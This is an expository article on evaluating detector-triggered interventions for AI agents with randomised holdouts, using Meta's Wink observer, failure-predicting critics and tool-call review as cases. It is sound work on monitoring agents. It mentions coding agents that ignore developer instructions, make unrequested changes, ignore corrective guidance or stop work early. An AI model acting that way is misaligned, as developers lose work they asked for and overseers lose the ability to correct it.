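# Randomised holdouts for interventions triggered by detected states in deployed AI systems

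## Why a triggered intervention needs a holdout

Many AI systems run alongside a detector, a rule or model that checks for signs of trouble. It may check for a coding agent (a language model that edits files and runs commands on its own) repeating one command over and over, or for a user whose messages suggest distress. When the detector finds such a state, the system responds with an intervention, such as adding guidance to the agent's instructions or showing the user a message.

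Nobody can tell whether a triggered intervention helps by looking only at the cases in which the system intervened. The system has to withhold the intervention from some cases at random, and somebody has to follow those cases as closely as the others. They make up the silent holdout. The method comes from clinical trials, but here a task enters the trial partway through, when a detector fires, and may enter it again a minute later.

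### From a stall to an outcome

A coding agent trying to repair a failing test may run it three times without changing any code and get the same error each time. A crude detector for this kind of stall fires whenever the last three commands and their outputs are identical. When it fires, the system assigns the stall to an intervention arm or a holdout arm by a coin toss or equivalent. In the intervention arm, it adds a nudge to the agent's context, a line of text that points out the repetition and suggests opening the source file. In the holdout arm, it adds nothing and the agent carries on. In both arms, the system logs the detection, the arm and the time, and later records the outcome, such as whether the agent left the loop within ten steps.

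In the holdout arm, the system withholds the nudge but does everything else the same way. If the team counts the ten steps from the nudge in one arm and from some later point in the other, the arms also differ in how the team measured them, and the comparison no longer means much. Running a detector on live traffic without ever acting on its output is called shadow mode. A holdout arm is in effect shadow mode for a random share of the stalls.

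An event is one real occurrence of the state and a detection is one firing of the detector, and the two come apart quickly. If the agent runs the test six times, the detector above fires at the third, fourth, fifth and sixth run: one event, four detections. A team that counts detections will think it has four times the data it has. Worse, if the system tosses a new coin at each firing, the same stall may get silence at the third run and a nudge at the fourth, after which it is a clean example of neither. (Computing the arm from an identifier of the event, by means of a hash, is one way to keep the detections together.)

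The unit of assignment, which goes into one arm as a whole, can be a detection, an event, a session or a user. Smaller units are more numerous, which improves precision, but an intervention on one can affect the next. There is some reason to expect this with agents. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors in recorded runs of agents that operate computers and websites. After an agent had recovered from one error by itself, it recovered from a later error in 76.0% of pairs where both errors were of the same type and 47.5% of pairs where the types differed. This is a correlation from runs where nobody intervened, but it suggests that help with one stall could easily affect the next.

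In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) accept that risk and randomise at every eligible decision within an agent's run, whereas earlier trials assigned the whole run to one arm. This lets them test at which points intervening helps. Earlier interventions change the situations in which later decisions arise, but each new assignment is still random given everything recorded up to that point.

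The team must also choose when to assign sessions. It can give half of all sessions the nudging feature from the start, although most will never stall, or it can wait to assign them until the detector fires. Waiting makes the effect easier to detect. Suppose that one session in twenty stalls, that about nine in ten finish their task, and that the nudge raises this share by 3 percentage points among the sessions that stall. Over all sessions the lift is 0.15 points. With 20,000 sessions in each arm, the standard error is about 0.3 points, so the effect is too small to distinguish from chance. Among the 1,000 stalled sessions in each arm, the lift is 3 points and the standard error is about 1.4. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) likewise argues that in web experiments, users whom the change never affects dilute the effect and add variance.

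A team that split its traffic before detection can still fix the comparison with a triggered analysis, which keeps only the sessions where the detector fired or would have fired. *Zero to Hero* (2021) defines this group as the units that would trigger the treatment if assigned to it. To find them in the control arm, the team has to run the detector there in shadow mode, and *Improving precision of A/B experiments using trigger intensity* (2024) warns that identifying every trigger takes a lot of resources. *Network experimentation at scale* (2020) adds the assumption that whether a unit triggers does not depend on its own or any other unit's arm. This is usually safe for the first stall in a session but may not be for the second, because a good nudge prevents second stalls, and those that still occur in the nudged arm are the ones that are hard to prevent. If the team instead assigns arms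 at the first detection, it gets the right group directly, and both arms are treated identically up to that moment.

### A recovery rate is not an effect

Suppose the detector has flagged 2,000 stalls and the system has nudged half of them at random. Of the 1,000 nudged stalls, 900 recover, but so do 870 of the 1,000 held-out stalls. The nudge therefore raises the recovery rate by an estimated 3 points, a net gain of about 30 recoveries. Even that estimate is imprecise, because with 1,000 stalls per arm the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 5.8 points. A dashboard showing only the 90% recovery rate among nudged stalls, which is about the rate Meta has reported for Wink, a system that corrects its coding agents, would make the nudge look much more effective.

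Causal inference has a notation for what the holdout supplies. For each stall, imagine two outcomes, of which only one ever comes about: Y(1), the result if the system nudges, and Y(0), the result if it stays silent, with 1 for a recovery and 0 for none. The average effect is

average effect = E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

where E stands for the average over all the stalls in question. In plain words, it is the share that would recover if the system nudged every stall, minus the share that would recover if it nudged none. Nobody can compute the difference for a single stall, since one of its two outcomes is always missing. Random assignment gets round this for the average. The held-out stalls are a fair sample of all the stalls, so their 87% estimates what the nudged ones would have done in silence, provided that a nudge to one stall does not alter the outcome of another. Where one session can stall repeatedly,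 the definition also has to say what happens at the later stalls, and Sawarni, Xing and their co-authors write this into their notation: the effect of intervening now, with later interventions still random, is a different quantity from its effect with none to follow.

The high figure in the silent arm is invented, but agents do recover without help. Of the 1,403 errors that Duan and colleagues catalogued, 725 were resolved without outside help, and the median time from error to recovery was two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks. A nudge that arrives at the second step will often be credited with a recovery that was already under way. Their data include no interventions, so we can't tell from them whether a nudge would have done better. Recovery and task success are also different outcomes, and a team has to decide which one it wants to improve. Agents that recovered from every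 error completed 60.0% of their tasks. Those that recovered from only some errors completed 18.0%, slightly fewer than the 20.6% for those that recovered from none.

A before-and-after comparison is a poor substitute for a holdout. Within a single stall, the detector fires only when the agent is stuck, so almost any change afterwards is an improvement. The 870 silent recoveries would pass the same test. Comparing the month before launch with the month after is better, but *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which deals with trials on human participants, still classes a simple before-and-after comparison as much less rigorous than a randomised one. Other things change in a month, especially the model. On tasks where all three of the desktop models in Duan and colleagues' data made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 43.8% of its errors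 and its successor Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 64.4%. A team that switched on a useless nudge in the week of that upgrade would have seen the recovery rate rise by about 20 percentage points.

Comparing detected cases with undetected ones errs in the other direction, making the intervention look worse than it is, because the detector picks out sessions that are going badly. If nudged sessions finish their task 90% of the time and sessions that never set off the detector finish 96% of the time, the nudge appears to lower the completion rate by 6 points, though it may have raised it by 3. Restricting the comparison to stalls that the detector missed does not help much. It probably missed them because they were short or unusual, so they still differ from the stalls it caught.

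In a laboratory, researchers can also compare actions by rewinding the agent to the same state. Ordinary logs hold only the outcome of the action the system took, so Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, replay an agent to a chosen point in a simulated environment and run each available action from there. This gives them one outcome for continuing and another for intervening. The method requires an environment that can be reset, which rules out a production database or an upset user. Each branch is also only one noisy sample. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the branches five times on 72 states in each of two environments, the best action changed on 4.2% of states in one and 8.3% in the other. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) uses the same kind of branching for tool-using agents, and there the best action changed on 345 of 725 states across three labelling runs.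 Near ties may explain part of the difference, because *Agents' Last Doubt* tries every legal intervention and so compares many options.

### Why an accurate detector does not settle the matter

A triggered intervention needs a holdout even when its detector accurately predicts which runs will fail, because acting on the warnings can still make outcomes worse. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, February 2026), a preprint by four employees of the AI company Writer, reports tests in which this happened.

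Their detector is a critic, a small language model that reads an agent's run so far and predicts whether it will fail. On unseen tasks from two question-answering benchmarks, HotPotQA and GAIA, it reached an AUROC of 0.94. AUROC is the probability that the critic gives a randomly chosen failing case a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the predicted risk passed 0.6, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a warning. It could intervene at most three times per task. They tested both interventions on three agents, with and without recalibrating the critic's probabilities, and added a third benchmark, ALFWorld, a simulated household in which the agents nearly always fail.

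| Benchmark | Agent | Success without critic (%) | Success with critic, worst to best of four settings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 | 49.7 to 54.7 |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 66.7 to 70.3 |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 34.7 to 38.5 |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9 | 8.9 to 14.5 |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4 | 23.3 to 31.1 |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7 | 12.2 to 16.7 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8 | 6.9 to 8.6 |
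| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7 | 13.4 to 15.8 |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1 | 15.3 to 16.6 |

MiniMax-M2.1 lost about 26 points on HotPotQA and 30 on GAIA in its mildest settings, and more in the others. GAIA contributed only 30 tasks, so small differences there mean little, but these losses are far larger than the noise. The only gain the paper counts as significant is Qwen's 2.8 points on ALFWorld, which it describes as directional evidence. That gain comes from the best of four settings, with a one-sided p-value of 0.014, in an experiment that could reliably detect only effects of about 4 points or more. The critic had never seen ALFWorld in training, and the 0.94 does not describe its accuracy there. So the harm occurred on the benchmarks where the critic had been shown to be accurate.

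The explanation is simple enough. An intervention can rescue a run that would have failed, which is a recovery, and it can wreck a run that would have succeeded, which is a disruption. Let p be the share of tasks that fail without intervention, r the share of those failures that the intervention turns into successes, and d the share of the would-be successes that it turns into failures. Recoveries then make up p·r of all tasks and disruptions (1−p)·d, and the difference is the net effect:

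change in success = p·r − (1−p)·d

Setting this to zero and solving for p gives the break-even failure rate

p* = d/(r+d)

below which the intervention does more harm than good. On a 50-task pilot in ALFWorld, Vasudev and colleagues estimated p at about 0.89, r at about 0.12 and d at about 0.56. The break-even point is 0.56/0.68, or 0.82. Since 0.89 lies above it, the formula predicts a gain: 0.89 × 0.12 is 0.107, 0.11 × 0.56 is 0.062, and the difference is about 4.5 points. (The pilot's best setting gained 4.7.) An intervention that ruins more than half of the runs that were going well comes out ahead, because so few were going well. But the numbers behind this are tiny. About 45 tasks in 50 failed, and 12% of 45 is five or six recoveries. With three, the predicted gain would have been nil.

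In a HotPotQA run, the agent often has the right answer at once, and an intervention can then disrupt it. Asked for a Cantonese slang term for Westerners that can also mean "ghost man", Qwen answered "Gweilo" straight away. With the critic switched on, it received three warnings, then returned Chinese characters instead of the English spelling and failed. All the traced disruptions came from interventions at the very start of runs that were already correct. Letting the critic choose when to intervene also made little difference. Qwen's success rate on HotPotQA was 57.0% when left alone, 51.0% with the critic, and 49.0% when actions were undone at random, as often as the critic would have undone them.

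Zhang and Chang (2026) restate the formula in *Component Replacement in LLM Agents*, an independent review of 348 studies, but they do not assume that r and d transfer from one setting to another, or think that the existing evidence establishes a general harm from accurate monitoring. That seems right, because the formula is an accounting identity that holds for any intervention, while the large losses were found with one agent and two blunt interventions. The original study's appendix also lists counts that do not fit the success rates in its main results: 61 recoveries and 62 disruptions for MiniMax on HotPotQA and GAIA together, which would make the net change almost zero, and 58 recoveries and 13 disruptions for GLM, which would be a clear gain. The direct comparison of agents with and without the critic is therefore firmer evidence than the explanation in terms of r and d.

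Even an accurate failure detector is not enough to decide when to intervene, because its score estimates only what happens if the agent continues, which is Y(0) in the notation above, while the decision depends on Y(1) − Y(0). Two runs can have the same 80% risk of failure when a stronger model could save only one of them. In the ALFWorld experiments of Zhang, Wan and their co-authors, among states with a failure score above 0.7, the best action was to hand over to an expert in 46% and to give up in 48%, and the score did not separate the two groups. When they trained the same controller design on the value of intervening instead of on failure, its regret, the average loss against the best action in each state, fell from 0.51 to 0.09. Outside a simulator, the obvious source of such training data is a system that sometimes withholds the intervention at random.

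### What the holdout leaves unknown

A holdout does not yield r and d, because each event is in only one arm and nobody can observe how the same stall would turn out both with the nudge and in silence. In the invented example, 87% of stalls recover in silence and 90% recover with the nudge. The nudge may have rescued 3 stalls in every 100 and harmed none, or it may have rescued all 13 that would have failed and caused 10 to fail that would have recovered. Both explanations produce the same recovery rates in the two arms.

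Kallus (2022) proves in *What's the Harm?* that more data of the same kind cannot settle this. For a yes-or-no outcome, even an infinitely large randomised trial only bounds the share of cases that the treatment harms. Here that share could be anywhere from 0 to 10%. In the formula, r could then be anywhere from 23% to 100%, and d anywhere from 0 to about 11%. Features recorded before assignment can narrow the range to the extent that they predict the outcome, but rarely to a single value. The net 3 points may be all that a team needs to decide whether to keep the nudge, but if the cases are people, it also matters whether the nudge harms none of them or one in ten.

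Vasudev and colleagues could measure r and d because they ran every task twice, once with the critic and once without. That works on a benchmark, but agents vary from run to run, so a difference between the two runs may not be due to the critic. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 software problems. One agent solved 34.4% of them on a single attempt and 52.9% at least once in five unchanged attempts. Setting the sampling temperature to zero, which should in theory make a model deterministic, did not remove the variation. Total scores hide most of it: *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) points out that two runs of one web agent can have nearly identical success rates but different outcomes on a meaningful share of tasks, and repeated runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of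 command-line tasks, also vary.

When two runs of a task disagree, a failure followed by a success looks like a recovery, and a success followed by a failure looks like a disruption. Suppose an agent has an even chance on each task and runs them all twice with no intervention. On average, half of the first run's failures succeed the second time and half of its successes fail, so a naive count gives r = 0.5 and d = 0.5. The ALFWorld pilot's 12% estimate of r may also come from this variation between runs. The pilot's average success rate was 10.7%, and an agent with that chance of success on every task would "recover" 10.7% of its failures on a plain rerun. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so plain reruns would recover somewhat fewer, but measuring how many would require comparing two runs of the baseline.

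The net change avoids this problem because lucky recoveries and unlucky disruptions cancel on average (in the even-chance example, 25 of each per 100 tasks). In a holdout, chance affects stalls with and without a nudge alike. It widens the interval around the 3-point estimate, but including more stalls narrows it.

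## Course correction for coding agents at Meta

Meta runs a system called Wink alongside its coding agents to detect and correct their misbehaviour. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) presents three kinds of evidence that the system works: recovery rates among the agents it corrected, a 15-day experiment on live traffic, and a smaller test that left a random share of misbehaviour uncorrected. The recovery rates are the weakest evidence of the three, although their figures are the most impressive.

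### How Wink intervenes

The agents run inside a code editor that thousands of Meta's developers use. Each run leaves a trajectory, a step-by-step record of the developer's messages, the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and their results. Every k steps, Wink sends the trajectory so far to an observer, a second language model that decides whether the agent is misbehaving and in what way. If it is, the observer also supplies a few dos and don'ts. The agent keeps working while the observer runs. After each of the agent's actions, Wink checks whether the observer has answered and, if so, adds any guidance to the agent's conversation as a system reminder that the developer never sees.

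In one case, a developer asked for a code review with a particular tool in its thorough mode, but the agent started collecting the changes and reading the files itself. After the guidance repeated the instruction, the agent ran the tool and finished the task. Nanda and colleagues call this kind of failure specification drift, which covers ignored instructions and unrequested changes. The observer also looks for infinite loops and for tool calls that keep failing because of the agent's own mistakes.

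Classifiers run over about 42,800 trajectories from five weeks of use detected at least one of these problems in 29.2% of them. Ignored instructions appeared in 15.95%, tool-call failures in 14.02%, unrequested changes in 6.62% and loops in 5.21%. Claude Opus 4.5 ignored instructions less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (13.19% against 18.69%) but got into loops more often (3.59% against 2.18%).

### Recovery rates from one arm

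The recovery rates come from 10,554 trajectories that received guidance in the treatment arm of the 15-day experiment. A language model judge read each trajectory up to the intervention and for 15 steps after it. It marked the agent as recovered if the misbehaviour had stopped and the agent was making clear progress. By this measure, agents recovered in 90.93% of the trajectories with one intervention and 79.07% of those with several. The judge didn't assess any control trajectories, so we can't tell how many of these agents would have recovered without guidance. Some would have, because Nanda and colleagues noticed that guidance sometimes arrived after the agent had recovered.

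Even as a plain description, the 90.93% is also too favourable. If the first guidance fails and the agent keeps looping, Wink intervenes again, and the trajectory moves into the group with several interventions. The group with one intervention therefore excludes many of the failures. Pooling the two groups gives 8,961 recoveries in 10,554 trajectories, or 84.9%. The gap between the groups is widest for reasoning problems such as loops (94.29% against 73.78%), and most trajectories with those problems had several interventions.

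In a manual check of some tens of trajectories, 85.71% of those the judge had marked as recovered really had recovered. If that figure holds for the group with one intervention, about 78% of its trajectories are confirmed recoveries. Even if every trajectory marked as not recovered had in fact recovered, the true rate could not exceed 87%. Nanda and colleagues call their estimate conservative because the judge marks unclear cases as not recovered, but their own precision figure implies that it is too high. The check was small, however, so the precision could easily be several points higher or lower.

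They also read a sample of the trajectories. Among the agents that did not recover, 37% had ignored the guidance and 22% had stopped work too early. An agent that stops early uses fewer tokens and makes fewer failed calls, so some of these failures could look like improvements in the live experiment's results.

### Fifteen days of live traffic

For that experiment, Meta switched Wink on for half of its traffic and off for the other half.

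| Metric | Change with Wink | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tool calls that fail | −4.2% (from 5.29% to 5.07%) | 0.0096 |
| Tokens per session | −5.3% | 0.003 |
| Engineer interventions per session | −4.2% | 0.014 |
| Agent execution time per session | −4.3% | 0.073 |

This is much better evidence than the recovery rates, because the assignment was random and none of the four metrics depends on the observer's or the judge's opinion. The effects are small. A drop of 0.22 percentage points is one fewer failed call in about 450. None of the metrics measures whether the agent did the task correctly. The number of engineer interventions comes closest, because a developer will usually step in when an agent gives up, but Wink can also raise this number. Nanda and colleagues found that correcting specification drift sometimes made the agent stop and ask the developer what to do. They do not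 say whether they split the traffic by developer or by session, or whether the token count includes the observer's own calls, each of which rereads the trajectory.

The comparison covers every session, including the 70% or so in which Wink had nothing to correct. Those sessions dilute the effect. If sessions with misbehaviour used as many tokens as the others, a 5.3% saving overall would mean a saving of about 18% in the sessions where Wink intervened. (They probably use more, which would make the saving there smaller in proportion.)

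The cost of dilution is easy to work out. Let f be the share of units that trigger the intervention, δ its effect on those units, n the number of units in each arm and σ² the variance of the outcome, which for simplicity is the same everywhere. The z-score is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. On average it is

all traffic: z = fδ / √(2σ²/n)

triggered units only: z = δ / √(2σ²/(fn))

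The all-traffic z-score is √f times the z-score from triggered sessions alone. Since z grows with the square root of n, the all-traffic comparison needs 1/f times the traffic to reach the same z. With f at 0.29, that is about 3.4 times, so Meta would have had to run its experiment for about 51 days to match what a triggered analysis could achieve in 15. The p-value of 0.073 for execution time corresponds to a z of about 1.8. If the measured effect is right and lies entirely in the triggered sessions, restricting the analysis to them would raise z to about 3.3. The real gain would probably be smaller, because sessions with loops and failed calls vary more in length than the rest.

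The furniture retailer Wayfair had a similar trigger rate in a test of AI-written review summaries, which only 34% of customers scrolled far enough to see. Wayfair's *When Assigned Isn't Exposed* reports that the add-to-cart rate changed by −0.01% over 4.2 million customers per arm, and by a statistically significant +0.20% among the 1.4 million per arm who reached the summaries. These figures don't quite match. The triggered customers should have lifted the overall rate by about 0.07%, so the others must have pulled it down by about 0.08%. Chance may explain that, and Wayfair considers the figures close enough. Wayfair also claims that at a 10% trigger rate, triggered analysis needs roughly 100 times fewer observations. That is correct for the observations analysed, but a site needs ten visitors to get one triggered visitor, so the saving in traffic is tenfold.

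Jeunen (2026), in *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation*, proves a more general result. Where two policies would take the same action, the outcome adds noise and tells us nothing about the difference between them. The proposed estimator multiplies each outcome by

weight = (p₁ − p₀) / p

where p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities that the new and the old policy would take the action the system took, and p is its probability in the experiment as a whole. In a 50-50 test of Wink, both policies do nothing when the observer finds no problem, so the weight is zero. When it finds one, the weight is (1 − 0)/0.5 = 2 if the system corrects the agent and (0 − 1)/0.5 = −2 if it stays silent. What is left is a triggered comparison. Its variance is never larger than that of the ordinary difference between arms. The proof concerns single decisions, however, and an agent may get guidance several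 times in one trajectory.

### Finding the silent detections

A triggered analysis of Wink would need counterfactual logging, a record of which control sessions would have received guidance. The 15-day experiment produced no such record because Meta switched Wink off in the control arm. Meta stores the trajectories and could run the observer over them afterwards. Up to the first detection, a stored control trajectory is the same text that the observer would have processed live. But a language model may give different outputs for the same text, so it is safer to run the observer live in both arms and log every output.

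*Improving precision of A/B experiments using trigger intensity* describes a method that reduces the work of such logging by checking only a sample of observations for triggers. In one real experiment, the method reduced the standard error by 36.48%. Sampling adds some bias, which shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of observations sampled. For coding agents, it would be better to sample whole sessions than single checks, because a skipped check might have been the first to fire.

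If a team didn't log triggers in the control arm, it can still recover some of the precision. *Zero to Hero* models which units trigger in the treatment arm, then uses that model to reweight the control arm to resemble the treated units that never triggered. The intervention affected neither group, so any remaining difference between them should be chance, and subtracting a multiple of it from the overall estimate removes noise. This reduced the variance by a factor of 60 in one experiment, but it works only if the reweighted control units resemble the untriggered treated units.

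When both arms have trigger logs, the untriggered sessions can be used to check the experiment. Wink can't correct an agent that it never flags, so these sessions should have the same outcomes in both arms. If they don't, something else differs, such as an observer that slows down the agent although it is supposed to run in the background. Deng and Hu (2015), in *Diluted Treatment Effect Estimation for Trigger Analysis in Online Controlled Experiments*, ran this check on three search-engine experiments at Microsoft and found no significant difference between the untriggered sessions (p = 0.23, 0.38 and 0.55). They point out that this does not prove that the effect on those sessions is zero. The share of sessions with at least one detection should also be the same in both arms, because Wink does not intervene before the first detection.

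The untriggered data can do more than reassure. Deng and Hu start from the overall difference between the arms, Δ(X), and subtract a multiple of the difference in the data that the treatment could not have affected, Δ(U):

adjusted difference = Δ(X) − θ·Δ(U)

Δ(U) is zero on average, so subtracting it introduces no bias. If the treatment arm receives easier sessions by chance, Δ(U) will usually reflect this, and the adjustment removes some of the chance difference. The best θ is the covariance of the two differences divided by the variance of Δ(U). In an experiment where 33% of users triggered the feature, the adjustment left 21% of the original variance, whereas the simple formula above would leave 33%. A test of Wink could also use data from before the first detection, such as the number of tokens the agent had already used.

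The team can convert a triggered effect into an effect on all traffic by multiplying by f when the metric is a total, but this can give the wrong answer when the metric is an average for each user. Suppose one developer has two sessions and Wink saves 100 seconds in one of them, while another has ten sessions and Wink saves 20 seconds in one. The savings per session are 50 and 2 seconds, which average 26. Multiplying the average saving in triggered sessions (60 seconds) by the average trigger rate (30%) gives 18. Deng and Hu use the same arithmetic, in milliseconds, to show that this multiplication fails when the effect and the trigger rate are correlated.

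### Shadow mode before a launch and beside it

The remaining Wink test is the closest to a silent holdout. On a separate fraction of live traffic, the observer ran every five steps, and for a random subset the system only recorded the observer's answers.

Many teams use shadow mode only as a trial period before launch. Wu (2026), in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, describes such a trial in a small system run by one independent researcher. The detector looks for internal errors that a language model has turned into fluent but false text. On its first run, it wrongly flagged star ratings that about ten sources legitimately repeat, and Wu fixed the rule the same day. It then raised no alarms for 26 days. Wu had decided in advance that switching it on would require no unfixed systematic false alarm, either a confirmed catch or a clean record, and almost no overhead on days without alarms. The detector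 did not fire in the 12 days of data after the switch, so Wu reports its precision as undefined.

The shadow period saved Wu from a false alarm that would have recurred daily, but it could not show whether acting on an alarm helps. Even with many alarms, a month of shadow mode followed by a month of action would be a before-and-after comparison, whereas Wink's test ran the silent and corrected cases at the same time.

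Two of Wu's mishaps could also ruin a holdout. The program that started the detector never loaded the file containing the on/off setting, so switching it on would have changed nothing. Wu found this in time, but on the first active day the system built the scoring prompt before the detector's verdicts reached the record. The scores therefore stayed the same, although the reports described the detector as affecting them. In an experiment, either fault would leave both arms without the guidance, and the results would seem to show that the guidance had no effect. The log should therefore record both which arm the system chose and whether the guidance entered the agent's conversation.

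### Five or six checks on one trajectory

In Wink's shadow test, the observer flagged misbehaviour in 18.61% of 3,864 checks without correction, from 711 trajectories, and in 15.14% of 4,168 checks with correction, from 759 trajectories. The difference is about 3.5 points, or nearly a fifth. Nanda and colleagues report a p-value of 0.00003274, which exaggerates the strength of the result. A standard test for two proportions, with a pooled rate of 16.8%, gives

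z = (0.1861 − 0.1514) / √(0.168 × 0.832 × (1/3,864 + 1/4,168)) ≈ 4.15

and this reproduces the published p-value. The test therefore treats all 8,032 checks as independent. But there are about 5.5 checks per trajectory, and each one rereads everything that the previous one read. An agent that is looping at step 10 may well still be looping at step 15, and the test counts it twice.

The design effect is the factor by which this kind of clustering inflates the variance. For trials that assign whole clusters, Kristunas, Smith and Gray (2017), in *An imbalance in cluster sizes does not lead to notable loss*, give the standard formula

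design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of observations in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between two observations from the same cluster. If ρ is 0, clustering costs nothing. If ρ is 1, all the checks on a trajectory together are worth one. The z-score shrinks by the square root of the design effect. With m at 5.5 and ρ at 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 4.5 × 0.3, or about 2.3, and its square root is about 1.5, which brings z down from 4.15 to about 2.7.

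Unequal cluster sizes reduce precision further. The formula then replaces m with (CV² + 1)m, where m is now the mean cluster size and CV is the standard deviation of the sizes divided by their mean. Nanda and colleagues don't publish ρ or the spread of trajectory lengths, so the following recalculation assumes values for ρ and, in the last column, a CV of 1.

| Assumed correlation ρ | Design effect, equal lengths | z, equal lengths | z, uneven lengths (CV = 1) |
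|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 4.15 | 4.15 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.7 |

With equal lengths, the result remains significant at the 5% level at both correlations, with p-values of about 0.007 and 0.02. At a correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 0.5 to 6.4 points, instead of 1.8 to 5.1. With uneven lengths at the same correlation, the result is no longer significant.

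These correlations are high by the standards of other fields. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most of those found in practice between 0 and 0.20. But they seem reasonable given Wink's own numbers. The silent arm had about 719 flagged checks. If they all came from 29% of its 711 trajectories, each affected trajectory had three or four flagged checks out of five or six, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.55. If the flags were spread over half the trajectories, the correlation would be a little over 0.2.

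Meta would not have to guess the correlation within clusters. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula for clustered standard errors that takes it from the data by adding up the products of the deviations for every pair of observations in a cluster. On three language-model benchmarks with related questions, the clustered errors were 1.1, 1.9 and 3.05 times as large as the naive ones. For Wink, each cluster should be the unit that Meta assigned at random. The separate counts suggest that Meta assigned trajectories, but Nanda and colleagues mention only a random subset. If Meta assigned developers, all of a developer's trajectories belong in one cluster.

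The observer both triggers the guidance and measures the outcome, a problem that better standard errors would not solve. If an agent swaps a loop that the observer recognises for one that it misses, the misbehaviour rate falls without benefiting anyone. The observer also reads the whole trajectory, which in the corrected arm includes Wink's guidance. A reminder about a loop could make the observer more likely to detect one, or more likely to treat the loop as resolved. A separate judge that reads both arms with the guidance removed would help, though the agent's replies may still reveal which arm it is in. The lower rates of failed calls and tokens in the 15-day experiment do not have this weakness, and are the main reason to think the improvement is real.

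### Why the first detection is different

The shadow test pools all the checks in a trajectory, but only those up to and including the first detection give a fair comparison. After that, the guidance affects which trajectories the observer flags again.

Suppose that 1,000 trajectories in each arm have a first detection. In the silent arm, 400 of them have a second. Of these, 250 are hard cases, in which the agent recovers 40% of the time, and 150 are easy cases, in which it recovers 90% of the time, so it recovers in 235 of the 400, or 59%. In the corrected arm, the first guidance resolves all the easy cases, so only the 250 hard ones reach a second detection, where guidance raises the recovery rate from 40% to 50%. Comparing the arms at the second detection would give a recovery rate of 50% with guidance and 59% without, so guidance would appear to do harm even though it helped at both points.

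The remedy is to start each unit's analysis at its first detection, keep all its later data, and count later detections as outcomes. If Meta randomises trajectories, the analysis starts at the first detection in each trajectory. If it randomises developers, the analysis starts at each developer's first detection in the whole experiment, since guidance on Monday may change how a developer words a request on Tuesday. This analysis estimates the effect of having Wink switched on from the first detection onwards, including any later guidance.

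Schultzberg and Ankargren, in *Reduce Dilution and Improve Sensitivity with Trigger Analysis*, recommend much the same for web experiments. They count users as exposed from the first time they could have noticed the change, and warn against any trigger that the treatment makes more or less likely. At Spotify, where they work, badly designed trigger filters are the most common reason the arms end up with the wrong proportions of users. In one subtle case, a new feature makes a page load slightly more slowly, and impatient users leave before they reach the trigger, but only in the treatment arm.

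### Guidance that arrives late

The agent keeps working while the observer reads, so the guidance reaches it some steps after the check that prompted it. By then, the agent may have finished its task or recovered by itself. Such recoveries typically took only two or three steps in Duan and colleagues' data.

The delay can bias the comparison if the two arms are measured from different starting points. The obvious start for the corrected arm is when the guidance enters the conversation. A silent arm has no such moment, so a team may start from the detection instead. Suppose that each arm has 1,000 detections, that in 120 cases the agent finishes successfully before the guidance could arrive, and that 85% of the remaining 880 recover with or without guidance, so the guidance has no effect. The corrected arm, which counts only delivered guidance, shows 748 recoveries in 880, or 85%, while the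 silent arm shows 868 in 1,000, or nearly 87%. If the 120 agents had given up instead, the silent arm would show 75% and the guidance would seem to add 10 points.

The system has to log, in both arms, the step at which the answer arrived and guidance entered the conversation or would have done so. If writing the guidance takes extra time, the silent arm must also write it and then discard it, or its answers will arrive sooner. The team can then measure the effect of Wink as it actually runs, including delays, by following every case from detection. Or it can measure the effect of guidance on the agents it reaches by following cases from the actual or would-be delivery step and excluding agents in either arm that had already finished. If the system checks again just before delivery to avoid interrupting an agent that has recovered, it must run the same check in the silent arm.

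## Tool-call review randomised at every decision

If a test assigns each Wink trajectory to one arm permanently, only the first detection in each trajectory gives a fair comparison. Randomising again at every detection makes the later ones usable too. In the example above, 400 silent trajectories and 250 corrected ones reached a second detection, and the corrected ones were harder. If the system randomises again at that point, about half of each group gets guidance. The guided and silent cases then have the same mix of easy and hard stalls and of earlier treatment.

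Sawarni and colleagues at Stanford make the strongest case for this design. Their main test uses τ-bench Retail, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of an online shop. The agent looks up accounts and changes orders by calling tools, and a stronger model can review a call before it runs. Reviews take time and money, so a shop would want to know which calls are worth reviewing.

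### What happens at each proposed call

When the agent proposes a call, the test system freezes the proposal and records everything that has happened so far. It then draws an assignment A, which is 1 for a review and 0 for direct execution:

P(A = 1 | H) = e(H)

The probability e(H) may vary with the recorded history H, as long as the team knows the probability and it is never 0 or 1. Sawarni and colleagues set it to 1/2 throughout. If the draw is 0, the call runs immediately. If it is 1, the reviewer, GPT-6 Luna, reads the store's policy, the tool descriptions, the visible conversation and the proposed call. It can approve the call, replace it with another, or suggest a question for the customer, but it can't look anything up in the store's database. The system draws again at the agent's next proposed call.

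The history at the t-th proposal is

Hₜ = (X, L₁, A₁, …, Aₜ₋₁, Lₜ)

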